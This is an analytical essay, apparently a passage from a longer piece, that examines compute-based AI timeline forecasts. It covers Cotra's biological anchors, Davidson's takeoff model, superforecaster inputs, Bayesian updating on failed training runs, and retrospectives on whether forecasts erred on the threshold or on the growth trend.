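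This makes the slowdown delay the threshold more than it would if software progress continued on its own. Suppose physical compute grows by 0.7 OOMs a year and software by 0.5, so that a threshold 6 OOMs away takes five years to reach. If compute growth halves and software continues as before, it takes about seven years. If software growth also halves, it takes ten.

From 2019 to 2025, time horizons and OpenAI's total research compute both grew at roughly constant rates. In the model, this is possible only if the horizon is a fixed power of effective compute, in which case halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the horizon. Whitfill and colleagues checked the power law with Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models, because the models in each family differ in compute but use nearly the same algorithms. The data roughly fit a power law over about four orders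 of magnitude of compute, with the horizon almost tripling for each tenfold increase in training compute.

They then used OpenAI's projections of its spending on compute to 2030. In this scenario, compute grows at nearly its historical rate until about 2028 and more slowly afterwards. AI with a 50% time horizon of one month arrives in 2033, compared with 2029 if the old trend continues. At 80% reliability, the same horizon arrives seven years later than on the old trend. As in the table above, the slowdown delays the harder milestones more because AI is further from them when growth slows.

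The delay depends heavily on the shape of the relationship. The most heavily trained models fell slightly below the straight line on a logarithmic plot, which may mean extra compute is becoming less effective. When Whitfill and colleagues allowed the line to bend, the delay for a one-week horizon at 50% reliability grew from two years to seven. If extra compute becomes more effective, the delays are shorter. The AI Futures forecasters assume something like this when they expect each doubling of the horizon to take less effective compute than the one before.

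The evidence for strict proportionality is not strong. Any two quantities that grow steadily over the same period will look proportional, so the horizon would also look proportional to OpenAI's total staff, which had been growing by 60% a year. When Whitfill and colleagues added research labour to the model, with total staff as a stand-in, halving the growth of compute still reduced the growth of the horizon by about 45%. The test with Llama and Qwen covers only two families of models, and the horizons for most of the data were inferred from benchmark scores. Time horizons have also grown faster since 2024, which doesn't fit the assumption of a constant rate.

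The model treats experimental compute as the only input to algorithmic progress, so it also rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI improves software faster and faster without more hardware. Its results apply only until AI begins to speed up research despite the compute bottleneck.

### Why many OOMs may take few years

In Davidson's model, AI below the threshold already speeds up the growth of effective compute, so later OOMs take less time than earlier ones. To see how strong this effect can be, suppose human researchers alone would raise effective compute by 0.4 OOMs a year, and AI goes from doing none of their research tasks to all of them over 4 OOMs. Suppose also that automation speeds up progress by a factor of 1/(1 − x) when AI does a share x of the tasks, which is the low end of Davidson's range.

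Without help from AI, each order of magnitude would take 2.5 years, so four would take ten years. With AI's help, the four take about 2.2, 1.6, 0.9 and 0.3 years, for a total of five. Davidson's simulations, which include more effects that speed up or slow down progress, give a slightly larger reduction.

Uncertainty about the last few OOMs therefore adds little uncertainty to the date. If the hardest tasks need one OOM more than expected, the transition spans 5 OOMs and takes 6.25 years, a delay of 1.25 years. But if every task needs one OOM more, AI begins to help one OOM later, and the delay is the full 2.5 years. Feedback makes a forecast more precise only if the forecaster knows roughly when AI starts to speed up research.

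The underlying trend also matters. If human researchers alone would achieve only 0.2 OOMs a year, all these times double, because AI multiplies the rate of progress people would make without it. Davidson attributes about six years of the difference between his dates and Cotra's to acceleration by earlier AI systems, and about two to faster growth in the share of world output spent on the largest training run. Other parts of his model push the dates later.

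### Which inputs matter most in Davidson's model

Davidson and Epoch AI also tested how much each input matters. They moved one input at a time from its conservative to its aggressive value, left the others unchanged, and looked at the effect on takeoff speed, measured mainly as the time between 20% and 100% automation. Davidson ranked the most important inputs as follows:

1. the training requirement for AGI
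2. the effective FLOP gap
3. the penalty for having many researchers work in parallel
4. the returns to software research
5. how much easier AI research is to automate than the rest of the economy
6. how much the remaining human tasks hold up research
7. how far extra computation per problem can replace training

The requirement and the gap, which together determine all the thresholds, take the top two places on the list. This agrees with the formula, in which the threshold contributes most of the uncertainty. The research inputs in third and fourth place affect the speed of the trend, but the growth rates of spending are not on the list.

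The test is weaker evidence than it may seem. It concerns the length of the transition, not its date, and an input can affect the two in opposite directions, as the gap does. The ranking also depends on the ranges Davidson chose. An input he varied over many OOMs will tend to rank above one he varied by a factor of two, even if the model responds more strongly to each OOM of the second. That is appropriate if the ranges reflect what people know, but critics who disagree about the ranges will get a different ranking.

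Changing one input at a time also misses how the inputs interact. A low requirement shortens the transition partly because companies can still greatly increase the share of the world's chips used for one training run. If they could not, the requirement might matter less. An analysis that varied all the inputs together could divide the variance among the individual inputs and their interactions. In the first example in this section, 86% of the variance comes from the threshold and 14% from the trend. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* calls the published test a "superficial sensitivity analysis", and the summary of the ranking gives no figures for individual inputs.

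Sarma and colleagues go further, calling the sensitivity of compute-based models "extreme" and writing that modest changes in estimates of biological efficiency can shift the biological anchors model's predictions by decades. That somewhat overstates the problem. Raising the estimate of the brain's computation by one OOM adds almost two OOMs to Cotra's neural-network hypotheses, or about five years at 0.36 OOMs a year. A shift of two decades would require changing the brain estimate by about four OOMs, which is not modest.

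### Other people's trends in Cotra's model

A different test keeps Cotra's threshold distribution and replaces her trends. Hadshar did this in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* with the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022. The 169 participants included 80 superforecasters, people with an exceptional record in earlier forecasting contests. Of them, 31 or 32 answered each question corresponding to Cotra's inputs.

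| Input | Cotra | Median superforecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest training run | $1 billion (2025) | $35 million (2024) |
| FLOP per dollar | 3.8e18 (2025) | 7e17 (2024) |
| Time for spending to double | 2.5 years | 8.4 years |
| Time for the price of compute to halve | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
| Time for better algorithms to halve the requirement | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years |

The figure of 3.8e18 FLOP per dollar comes from Cotra's 2022 update, and the other figures in her column are those of the original report. Hadshar also ran the model with the superforecasters' 5th and 95th percentiles, combining the fastest plausible values of every input in one case and the slowest in the other. The model then gave these probabilities that the compute for transformative AI would be attainable:

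| Source of the trends | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | 8% | 46% | 78% | about 2050 |
| Superforecasters, fastest | 6% | 32% | 71% | about 2065 |
| Superforecasters, median | 3% | 20% | 60% | about 2090 |
| Superforecasters, slowest | 1% | 7% | 31% | after 2100 |

Replacing the trends therefore moved the median date by about 40 years, even though the threshold distribution stayed the same. Spending growth accounted for most of the difference, followed by the price of compute. This is compatible with the ranking in Davidson's test because Hadshar measured how far other trends would move the forecast, while the formula measures how much uncertainty about the trend widens it.

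The shift is large even though the superforecasters' three trends add up to about 0.30 OOMs a year, not far below the 0.36 in the simplified calculation for Cotra's report. The superforecasters start more than two OOMs lower, because they expect a cheaper training run and less compute per dollar. More than half of their growth also comes from algorithms, and Cotra's model limits how far algorithms can improve. Once algorithms reach that limit, spending and hardware add only 0.11 OOMs a year on the superforecasters' figures, compared with 0.24 on Cotra's. The limit probably also explains why slowing the superforecasters' algorithmic progress, from a halving time of 1.6 years to 2.7, did not change the results much.

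At such low growth rates, a small change in the trend can move the date by years. If a threshold is 7 OOMs away and effective compute grows by 0.11 OOMs a year, an extra 0.01 OOMs a year brings the date forward by more than five years. At 1 OOM a year, the same addition brings it forward by less than a month.

The range between the fastest and slowest cases is probably too wide. Hadshar treats it as a 90% confidence interval for the median date, but each end combines extreme values of every input. If the errors in those inputs are at least partly independent, those combinations are much less likely than any single extreme value.

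The comparison of inputs is also imperfect. The tournament asked for the retail price of chips, although large companies pay less, and measured algorithmic progress only in image recognition. Some of the superforecasters' near-term figures already looked too low in 2023. The result also depends on Cotra's threshold distribution, because if the threshold were low enough, even the superforecasters' slow trends would be compatible with transformative AI within a few years.

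The superforecasters would probably reject the model. With their trends, it gives about a 35% chance that the compute for transformative AI will be attainable by 2070. When the organisers asked them directly, their median probability of transformative AI by that year was 3.75%. Part of the gap comes from the question's definition, which required world output to grow by more than 15% in a single year. That takes deployment as well as a trained system. Their median was 13% on a separate question about AGI, which also counted cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour.

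That is still about a third of what the model gives with their own trends. Disagreement about spending, chip prices and algorithms therefore explains only part of the gap between the superforecasters' forecasts and Cotra's. The superforecasters may think transformative AI requires much more compute than Cotra estimates, or that compute is the wrong basis for the forecast. The tournament had no question about how much compute transformative AI would take, so its results can't distinguish between these explanations.

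## How should the distribution change when a larger model falls short of the threshold?

Forecasters can't look up where the threshold lies, but each time a larger model still lacks the capability, they gain evidence that the threshold is above that model's effective compute.

Bayes' rule turns that observation into a new distribution. The forecaster takes each possible threshold, multiplies its probability by the chance of seeing what she saw if the threshold were really there, and rescales the results to sum to one. Suppose the largest run so far used 10^x FLOP of effective compute and fell short. If the threshold were at or below x, the run would have succeeded, so she multiplies those values by zero. If it were higher, the run was bound to fail, so she multiplies those values by one. For any level y above x, the new distribution is

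F_new(y) = (F(y) − F(x)) / (1 − F(x)).

If a model with 1e27 FLOP of effective compute falls short of the threshold, truncation removes the probability at or below 1e27 and rescales the rest to total 1. All the remaining probabilities grow by the same factor, so the failure doesn't change how likely 1e30 is relative to 1e35.

The hazard per OOM is the probability that the next tenfold increase crosses the threshold, given that nothing has crossed it yet:

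h(x) = (F(x + 1) − F(x)) / (1 − F(x)).

### A worked example

Take a threshold distribution that is normal over the exponents, with a mean of 32 and a standard deviation of 3.

| Largest run that fell short | Probability removed | New mean | Hazard for the next OOM | OOMs from that run to the new median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1e27 FLOP | 5% | 32.3 | 5% | 5.2 |
| 1e30 FLOP | 25% | 33.3 | 16% | 3.0 |
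| 1e33 FLOP | 63% | 35.1 | 32% | 1.7 |

Each failure raises the estimate of the threshold, but by less than compute has grown. As compute grows by 3 OOMs, from 1e27 to 1e30 FLOP, the median threshold rises by only 0.8 OOMs. If that growth takes three years, the median date moves almost ten months later, and the remaining wait shortens from 5.2 years to 3.0. A forecaster whose median date moves slightly later every year may therefore be applying the rule correctly.

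How the hazard behaves depends on the shape of the prior, which forecasters have to justify on other grounds. The table compares the normal distribution with three others. The power-law tail has a 10% hazard, and the last row uses the version of Davidson's trial-counting formula that gives a 50% chance of reaching the threshold by 1e41 FLOP, the compute attributed to evolution.

| Prior | Hazard after failure at 1e27 | Hazard after failure at 1e30 | OOMs to the median at 1e27 | OOMs to the median at 1e30 |
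|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal over the exponents | 5% | 16% | 5.2 | 3.0 |
| Log-uniform from 1e26 to 1e41 | 7% | 9% | 7.0 | 5.5 |
| Power-law tail | 10% | 10% | 6.6 | 6.6 |
| Trial counting from 1e21 | 3.7% | 3.3% | 26 | 29 |

Under the log-uniform distribution, 14 equally likely OOMs remain after a failure at 1e27 FLOP and 11 after a failure at 1e30, so the hazard per OOM rises slowly from 1/14 to 1/11. With a power-law tail, the probability that the threshold lies above C FLOP is proportional to C^(−k). Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies that probability by 10^(−k), so the hazard stays constant and the median stays 6.6 OOMs ahead. If compute grows at a steady rate, a forecaster using this distribution will always predict the capability to be the same number of years away, as Platt's law says people do. Under trial counting, each failure lowers the estimated chance of success at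 the next OOM, and the median rises by two OOMs for every OOM that compute grows.

The chance of reaching the threshold in a given year depends on how fast compute grows, so it doesn't necessarily rise when the hazard per OOM does. In the normal example, the hazard is more than three times as high at 1e30 FLOP as at 1e27. If compute growth has slowed from 1 OOM a year to 0.3 by then, the yearly chance is about 5% at both points.

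### Cotra's cut at the low end

Cotra applied a softer version of truncation to all six of her hypotheses. She assigned zero probability to thresholds below about 1e23 FLOP, the compute DeepMind used for AlphaStar. Between 1e23 and 1e27, she applied a discount that shrank linearly with the logarithm of compute, so a threshold at 1e25 kept half its probability before rescaling. She applied no discount above 1e27.

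The cut removed about 30% of the lifetime hypothesis, 10% of the short-horizon hypothesis and less than 5% of each of the others. In a mixture, such losses should also lower a hypothesis's weight, because a hypothesis that gave more probability to values now ruled out predicted the evidence less well. If the lifetime hypothesis had started with a weight of 7%, losing 30% of its probability would have brought it down to about the 5% that Cotra gave it. (She describes the loss as almost a factor of two, but losing 30% is a factor of 1.4.)

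Cotra's reason was economic. AlphaStar cost about $1 million to train, and AI companies could have spent far more if they had expected a large profit. At the 1e17 FLOP per dollar she assumed for 2020, even 1e27 FLOP would have cost $10 billion. If that much compute were enough for a transformative model, investors would have been vastly undervaluing AI companies. The annual value that AI adds to the economy would also have been about to jump from hundreds of billions of dollars to hundreds of trillions, with no intermediate stage. Cotra didn't think markets are always efficient or progress always continuous, but she would have expected AI to be earning much more already if the threshold were so close.

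This argument is weaker evidence than a failed experiment would be. Nobody had trained a model with 1e26 FLOP by 2020, so the discount at that level is based on companies' decisions not to buy that much compute. They may have held back because they didn't know it would work. Cotra's definition of the threshold also allows for years of experiments at that scale, which no company had carried out. Even the hard cut at 1e23 is open to question. AlphaStar's developers built it to play StarCraft, so its limits are weak evidence about what the same compute could have done on other tasks.

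A capability may also exist before anyone elicits or sells it. In 2022, Cotra was somewhat surprised that companies hadn't done more to commercialise language models, and took this as a sign that the models were less impressive than they had seemed or harder to turn into products. A commenter suggested that large companies were holding them back for fear of a scandal. A few months later, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which used much the same kind of model and reached a mass market.

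Bayes' rule can allow for the possibility that testers missed a capability the model could have shown. Let q be the probability that a capability within reach would have gone unnoticed. The forecaster multiplies the probability of thresholds at or below x by q instead of zero. In the normal example, with a failure at 1e30 FLOP and q at 30%, 9% of the distribution stays at or below 1e30 and the hazard for the next OOM is 14% instead of 16%. If the threshold is in that 9%, the capability's arrival date no longer depends on compute growth, only on when somebody finds out how to get the capability from existing resources.

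Cotra's discount can be read as a claim that q rises from zero for thresholds at 1e23 FLOP to one for thresholds at 1e27. Some readers later reduced or abandoned the discount. One argued that both reasons for it, that somebody would already have succeeded and that models learn inefficiently, had weakened once language models began to learn tasks from a few examples.

A forecaster who has made the discount should not count the same evidence twice. Cotra's calculation had already removed roughly 65% of the probability of a threshold at PaLM's 2.5e24 FLOP, so only the other 35% remained to be removed when PaLM turned out not to be transformative.

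### When the larger model partly succeeds

Truncation uses only the fact that the model failed. But if ability rises smoothly with compute, how nearly the model succeeded is also evidence about the distance to the threshold. Let T be the threshold and s the model's measured performance. The combined update is

P(T | evidence) ∝ P(T) × P(no success | T) × P(s | T, no success).

The second factor truncates the distribution, using q instead of zero if necessary. The third factor is high for thresholds that would make the observed performance likely. It has to be conditional on the failure, because performance below the required level already implies that the model failed.

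The factors can have opposite effects. In the earlier example of a normal prior and a failure at 1e30 FLOP, suppose a forecaster can estimate from the model's performance how many OOMs it falls short, with a standard deviation of 2 OOMs.

| What the model's performance suggests | New mean | Hazard for the next OOM |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond the failure itself | 33.3 | 16% |
| It is 1 OOM short | 31.9 | 27% |
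| It is 3 OOMs short | 32.9 | 11% |
| It is 5 OOMs short | 34.1 | 3% |

In the second row, the estimated threshold is slightly below the original 32 even though the model failed. The failure had much less effect on the estimate than what the model could do. In the third row, both the mean and the hazard are lower than after the failure alone. The hazard is lower because the evidence also makes thresholds just above 1e30 less likely.

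The third factor is the hardest to use because the forecaster needs to know how well a model 1 or 5 OOMs short of the threshold would perform, and nobody has ever seen a model whose distance from the threshold was known. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) explains that the AI Futures Model avoids this problem by assuming a required time horizon.

Forecasters usually do this step by judgement. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research roughly halved his probability of full automation of AI research within three years, based on the year's results. In 2026, he updated in the other direction after partial successes. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) estimates that the 50% time horizon is around 20 times longer on large software tasks whose results are easy to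 check than on METR's tasks, while he had expected it to be about four times longer.

Those successes changed his view of how fast AI would progress as well as how far away the threshold was. AI that is useful at a lower level of ability starts to speed up research sooner, so he now expected progress to be faster in 2026 than in 2025, where before he had expected it to be slightly slower. Updating only the threshold distribution would miss this change.

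### A result that everyone expected

People often asked Rohin Shah whether an impressive new model had shortened his timelines. He replied, in what he called an unfair rant, that they couldn't know which way his timelines should move without knowing what he had expected. If he could predict that the next model would shorten his timelines, he should have shortened them already.

The worked example follows this principle. After the failure at 1e27 FLOP, the forecaster has a mean of 32.3 and gives a 21% chance that a run of up to 1e30 will cross the threshold. Success would lower her mean by 3.5 OOMs to 28.8, while failure would raise it by only 1 OOM to 33.3, because she mostly expects failure. Weighted by their probabilities, the two changes cancel.

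Shah recalled only two major changes in his own views. The first came when OpenAI's Dota program succeeded with a standard training method, which surprised him because he had thought such a long game would require new methods for planning at several levels. He immediately started looking for a better model of AI progress, but took more than a year to find one he liked. The second came when he adopted the timelines of the biological anchors report, mostly because the report matched his own model and worked out the consequences.

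Someone replied that new results can still change the weights on Cotra's hypotheses, and Shah agreed. But a result does this only if the hypotheses disagree about it. The odds between two of them change by the ratio

P(s | first hypothesis) / P(s | second hypothesis).

Better scores on short tasks do little to distinguish the lifetime hypothesis from the longer-horizon ones, because all of them predict such gains. Another participant in the discussion suggested looking for models that get better at long tasks after training almost entirely on short ones. This would favour the hypotheses that require less compute. However, Cotra's hypotheses all allow for some transfer of this kind, and they don't predict how much a model far below the threshold should show, so it's hard to tell whether a result is surprising.

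People's memories of what they expected aren't much help either. In *My picture of the present in AI* (2026), Greenblatt first judged that Anthropic's Claude Mythos was about as good as he had expected. He later decided that he had expected an advance worth six or seven months of ordinary progress, close to the actual eight or so, but hadn't adjusted his other estimates to match. He raised his estimate of the model's 80% time horizon from about 2.5 hours to 3.5. He also told readers to discount his claim to have foreseen the advance, since he hadn't written the prediction down. Shah's principle rules out updating on what one already believed, but a forecaster's published numbers may not reflect everything she believed.

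### Cotra's revision of 2022

Two years after finishing the report, Cotra moved her median date for TAI from about 2050 to about 2040. She raised her probability of TAI by 2036 from 15% to 35%, and gave 15% by 2030 and 60% by 2050. Going from 15% to 35% roughly triples the odds, so she treated what she had seen and thought about since 2020 as about three times as likely in a world where TAI arrives by 2036 as in one where it doesn't.

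She listed her reasons for shorter timelines roughly in order of importance:

| Reason | What it changes |
|---|---|
| AI that automates most AI research would be enough, because it could soon help build AI that automates the rest of science | The target, which lowers the threshold |
| Such AI may not have to learn unfamiliar skills efficiently | The horizon length |
| Scaling up language models deserves a hypothesis of its own | Adds a horizon of about 1 second, compared with an average of 32 for short horizons |
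| Profits from AI pay for more research, and AI speeds that research up | The trend |
| Deep learning had gone two more years without hitting a wall | Confidence that scaling works |
| Scores on some benchmarks had risen faster than forecasters predicted | The estimate of recent progress |
| A dollar bought nearly ten times as much compute in 2020 as she had assumed | The starting point of the trend |

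Only the fifth and sixth reasons are responses to what new models did, and she called the fifth a modest change because she had already given an 80% chance in her report that scaling would work. The first three came from reconsidering what a transformative model has to do. To illustrate the first, she supposed that human researchers would need ten years to build an AI scientist, but only one year if AI made their work ten times faster.

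Part of the move from 2050 to 2040 therefore comes from a change in what Cotra was forecasting. That change is legitimate if automated AI research leads to the rest within a year or two, but it means her two medians are not estimates of exactly the same quantity. She also described pressure to change her mind too slowly, because a large revision makes the earlier view look unreasonable, and pressure in the other direction from friends and colleagues who expected AI soon.

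Readers noticed that Cotra's new probabilities rise quickly until 2040 and slowly afterwards. If TAI hasn't arrived by 2036, her numbers imply a 23% chance in the next four years, or about 6% a year. If it hasn't arrived by 2040, they imply a 20% chance in the next ten, or about 2% a year. Cotra answered that spending on training was rising very fast and would become hard to increase once the largest runs cost tens of billions of dollars. At a constant hazard per OOM, her numbers would require compute growth to slow by a factor of nearly three around 2040. A slowdown that large is plausible, but as one reader pointed out, nobody can be sure it will happen then, and spreading it over several possible dates would smooth out the drop in the yearly chance.

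### How a better recipe raised the requirement

DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla results were evidence in the opposite direction. They indicated that the best use of compute is to increase data in direct proportion to parameters, at about 21 tokens per parameter, whereas Cotra had assumed that data should grow more slowly than parameters.

When someone who had rebuilt the neural-network part of Cotra's model put in the new figures, the median requirement rose by about 2.5 orders of magnitude (OOMs), the 5th percentile by 2 and the 95th by 3.5. At 0.36 OOMs a year, 2.5 OOMs amount to about seven years, but only for the neural-network hypotheses, which have 65% of the weight.

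The size of the change is uncertain. The replica previously assumed about 1.6e11 data points for a model with 1e12 parameters, whereas Cotra's central values give about 7e12. Her brain-based model already needed two data points per parameter, so raising that to 21 adds only one order of magnitude. A comment on *Training compute optimal large language models*, a forum post about the Chinchilla paper, also gives a factor of ten for models 100,000 times larger than those of the time.

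People also disagree about the direction of the change. DeepMind had found a way to reach any given performance with less compute, and the old way of training was still available, so it seems perverse for the discovery to postpone TAI. Another commenter on the same post thought the discovery should shorten timelines overall.

Cotra's method fixes the size of the model by comparison with the brain, so a recipe that uses more data raises the total compute required. If the performance the model has to reach is fixed instead, the same recipe lowers the total. Cotra's approach makes sense if evolution balanced brain size and experience to make the best use of compute. But an animal can double its experience only by living twice as long or taking in information twice as fast, which is probably much harder than collecting more text is for a developer. If so, brains are larger than they would be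 if experience were easier to get, and a smaller model trained on more data might match them.

The second approach fits the definition of the threshold better, because a better training recipe cannot raise the minimum compute needed. Chinchilla could still justify a higher estimate if it showed that Cotra was too optimistic about how much brain-sized models learn from little data. That would correct her estimate of how performance depends on data, and the compute estimate should also be reduced correspondingly for the compute that the new recipe saves.

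### How much compute did the model use?

Truncation needs a value for x, which developers of closed models have mostly stopped publishing. In July 2026, Epoch AI still listed xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5e26 FLOP. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) has since given estimates of how much compute five leading developers use, but these divide each company's total between research, training and inference and don't show how much went into a particular model.

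For the closed frontier models of 2026, the public figures for training compute seem to be informal guesses. Greenblatt first guessed 1e27 FLOP for Claude Mythos, based on Anthropic's total compute supply, and later guessed about 5e26. A commenter on *My picture of the present in AI* thought 1e27 was reasonable for both Mythos and an OpenAI model then known as Spud. He assumed that a company could use 300 megawatts of chips for one run, which provides about 4e20 FLOP per second. Over three months at 40% utilisation, that comes to 1.3e27 FLOP.

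The gap between these guesses hardly matters if the distribution is wide. In the normal example, a failure at 5e26 FLOP removes 4% of the probability, and a failure at 1e27 removes 5%. The conversion from physical FLOP to effective compute matters far more. The next table starts with 1e27 physical FLOP in 2026 and applies three of the published rates of software progress to the six years since 2020.

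| Yearly gain in software efficiency | Equivalent in 2020 FLOP | Probability removed by a failure | Hazard for the next OOM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6× | 2e28 | 10% | 8% |
| 3× | 7e29 | 24% | 15% |
| 10× | 1e33 | 63% | 32% |

The same failed model can thus remove anywhere from a tenth to nearly two thirds of the distribution. The largest training run also doesn't necessarily have the most effective compute. Grok 4 was not much better than the smaller GPT-5, and according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, some people suspect that xAI's algorithms were behind those of its rivals. A forecaster who treats Grok 4 as the strongest test so far may remove too much of the distribution.

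When developers publish too little, Epoch AI can estimate a model's training compute by comparing its benchmark scores with those of models whose compute is known. In tests on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, which is accurate enough for truncating a wide distribution. But a forecaster who estimates x this way can't also count the scores as independent evidence of how close the model came to the threshold. Epoch AI doesn't apply the method to reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and o3, because the extra computation they use while answering changes the relationship between training compute and scores.

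## Did the forecasts made since 2020 err on the threshold or on the trend?

A predicted date can be wrong because the forecaster misplaced the threshold or misjudged how fast effective compute would grow. Since Cotra's report, effective compute has grown much faster than she or Davidson assumed. It is harder to say whether they also misplaced the threshold, because no developer has reached it.

### The record of the inputs

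Cotra's forecast of physical compute has held up well. She expected the largest training run of 2025 to cost about $1 billion. She assumed that a dollar bought 1e17 FLOP in 2020 and that this amount would double every two and a half years, so $1 billion would buy 4e26 FLOP in 2025. The largest known run, Grok 4, used about 5e26 FLOP.

In passages that Hadshar quotes, Cotra calls her hardware price forecasts "the most likely to be knowably mistaken" of all her estimates, because she had not interviewed any hardware experts. The close match may be partly luck. In 2022 she raised her estimate of FLOP per dollar. At the new price, a billion dollars in 2025 would have bought 3.8e27 FLOP, about eight times as much as Grok 4 used.

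The superforecasters in Hadshar's comparison did worse despite having two more years of data. Their median forecasts for 2024 were spending of $35 million on a training run and 7e17 FLOP per dollar, which together imply a run of 2.5e25 FLOP. GPT-4, which was trained with roughly 3e25 FLOP, came out in March 2023, less than five months after the tournament closed.

The large error was in forecasting algorithmic progress. Cotra assumed that algorithms would improve by roughly 30% a year, while Epoch AI usually estimates a threefold improvement a year for language models. Over five years, these rates compound to gains of about fourfold and 240-fold, a difference of 1.8 orders of magnitude.

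Cotra wrote that she had spent less time on this input than on any other main part of her model. The image-recognition study she relied on implies a gain of about 1.7 times a year. She assumed a slower rate because researchers can optimise directly for a narrow benchmark, but can improve a transformative model only through proxies, and perhaps only by solving several separate problems. Her adjustment explains less than a third of the shortfall, measured in orders of magnitude. The rest comes from the study's own rate, which measured progress towards an easy target.

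The table shows how correcting a simplified version of Cotra's trend changes the forecast date when the threshold stays at 3e34 FLOP, near the middle of her distribution. The corrected level for 2025 is Grok 4's 5e26 FLOP multiplied by five years of software progress at threefold per year.

| Trend | Effective compute in 2025 (2020 FLOP) | Growth after 2025 | Year it reaches 3e34 |
|---|---|---|---|
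| Cotra's assumptions, simplified | 1.6e27 | 0.36 OOMs a year | 2045 |
| Corrected level, her growth rate afterwards | 1.2e29 | 0.36 OOMs a year | 2040 |
| Corrected level, twelvefold growth a year afterwards | 1.2e29 | 1.08 OOMs a year | 2030 |

Correcting the trend alone therefore brings her median threshold within reach by 2030. But only five of the fifteen years come from progress that has already happened, and the other ten depend on developers keeping up the recent pace until 2030.

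The answer also depends on which measurement of software progress is right. The last date in the table becomes 2033 if algorithms improve 1.6-fold a year, the low end of the published estimates, and the end of 2026 if they improve tenfold a year.

### Crox's re-run of Davidson's model

In 2025, John Crox put newer data into the interactive version of Davidson's model, which forecast full automation around 2040 with its original settings. He changed the trend and the threshold separately, then together.

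He used Epoch AI's figures for the trend. Physical training compute was growing four- to fivefold a year and algorithms were improving threefold a year, so effective compute was growing about twelvefold a year, compared with the 2.5-fold implied by the original settings.

The model calculates the rate of software progress from the growth of research inputs, so Crox couldn't enter a rate directly. To make efficiency grow about threefold a year, Crox kept Davidson's 1.25 doublings of efficiency per doubling of research inputs and set the inputs to grow 2.4-fold a year (2.4^1.25 ≈ 3).

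For the threshold, he started from what existing AI could do, a method the next part explains, and lowered the requirement for full automation from 1e36 FLOP to about 2e32. The model gave these dates:

| | Requirement of 1e36 FLOP | Requirement of 2e32 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Effective compute initially grows 2.5-fold a year | 2040 | 2032 |
| Effective compute initially grows twelvefold a year | late 2034 | late 2028 |

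The new threshold brings the date forward by eight years with the old growth rate and by six with the new one. The new growth rate brings it forward by five or six years with the old threshold, but only three or four with the new one. The effects overlap because shortening the distance to the threshold saves less time when compute grows faster. Crox attributed about half of the total change to the new growth rate, which is at the high end of what his results support.

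His headline date of around 2030, which is later than the model's late 2028, is the mean of three scenarios he worked out in spreadsheets. They put full automation in 2026, in 2027 or 2028, and in 2035. In the central scenario, growth in physical compute slows from about fourfold a year to 2.5-fold by the early 2030s, because data centres would otherwise cost hundreds of billions of dollars each. In the 2026 scenario, AI does all tasks by the end of the year, which is less than three months away.

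### How much rests on 2.5%

Crox assumed that the best AI systems of late 2024, such as OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, could automate 2.5% of the tasks in AI research. He put their effective compute at about 1e27 FLOP, measured against 2022 algorithms. He followed Davidson's report in assuming that going from 1% automation to 20% takes 2 orders of magnitude more effective compute, and that going from 20% to 100% takes another 4.

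If each doubling of the share between 1% and 20% takes the same amount of effective compute, going from 1% to 2.5% takes 0.6 of the 2 OOMs. That leaves 1.4 OOMs to 20% and 5.4 to full automation. Adding 5.4 OOMs to 1e27 FLOP gives a new requirement of about 2.5e32 FLOP, close to the figure Crox used.

The same calculation with other shares gives:

| Share of AI research that late-2024 AI could automate | Distance to full automation | Requirement |
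|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 6.9 OOMs | 8e33 FLOP |
| 1% | 6 OOMs | 1e33 FLOP |
| 2.5% | 5.4 OOMs | 2.5e32 FLOP |
| 10% | 4.5 OOMs | 3e31 FLOP |

Crox considered anything from 1% to 10% plausible. The requirement changes by only 1.5 OOMs across that range, or about a year and a half at twelvefold annual growth. The share would have to be about 0.01% for the requirement to return to 1e36 on this curve. So the exact value of 2.5% matters less than the claim that AI had begun to automate research at all.

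His evidence for that claim was indirect. On a METR test of machine-learning research tasks, the best systems matched people given about four hours. As a rough check, he guessed that researchers would pay around $500 a month for AI tools, a little over 1% of a $500,000 salary. But a test of selected tasks doesn't measure the share of a job that AI can do, and people may pay for a tool that makes them faster at tasks it can't automate.

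The evidence also doesn't match the requirement, because the 2.5% refers to AI research and the requirement is for the whole economy, which Davidson's model treats as harder to automate. In that model, AI that can do 20% of research tasks can do only about 6% of all tasks. If the same ratio holds at lower levels, Crox's requirement should be about 0.8 OOMs higher.

The distance between the thresholds is the bigger problem. A share of 2.5% at 1e27 FLOP contradicts Davidson's original central case, in which automation doesn't start until 1e30. Crox resolved this by lowering all the thresholds and keeping the distances between them. He could instead have kept the 100% threshold at 1e36 and widened the distance between 1% and 100% from 6 OOMs to 10. The distance between 20% and 100% would then be 6.7 OOMs, which is still within the range Davidson considered plausible, so a forecaster can't infer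 the length of the rest of the curve from its start.

Later estimates have the same problem. Thomas Kwa assumed at least 25% automation in January 2026, which on Crox's curve would leave less than 4 orders of magnitude to go, but his middle estimate of the distance to 99% automation was about 6. He estimated a longer remaining distance than Crox despite assuming far more automation, because he used a different curve and probably a looser definition of automating a task.

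### Alexander's verdict

Scott Alexander's 2026 retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, attributes almost all of the error to the trend. In his view, Cotra and Davidson were close on spending and hardware prices but far too low on algorithmic progress. He says they expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold.

His estimate that effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year, or 1.03 orders of magnitude, is nearly the same as Crox's estimate of 12-fold, or 1.08. Both use Epoch AI's figure of threefold annual software progress, and they differ only in whether physical compute grows 3.6-fold or fourfold a year.

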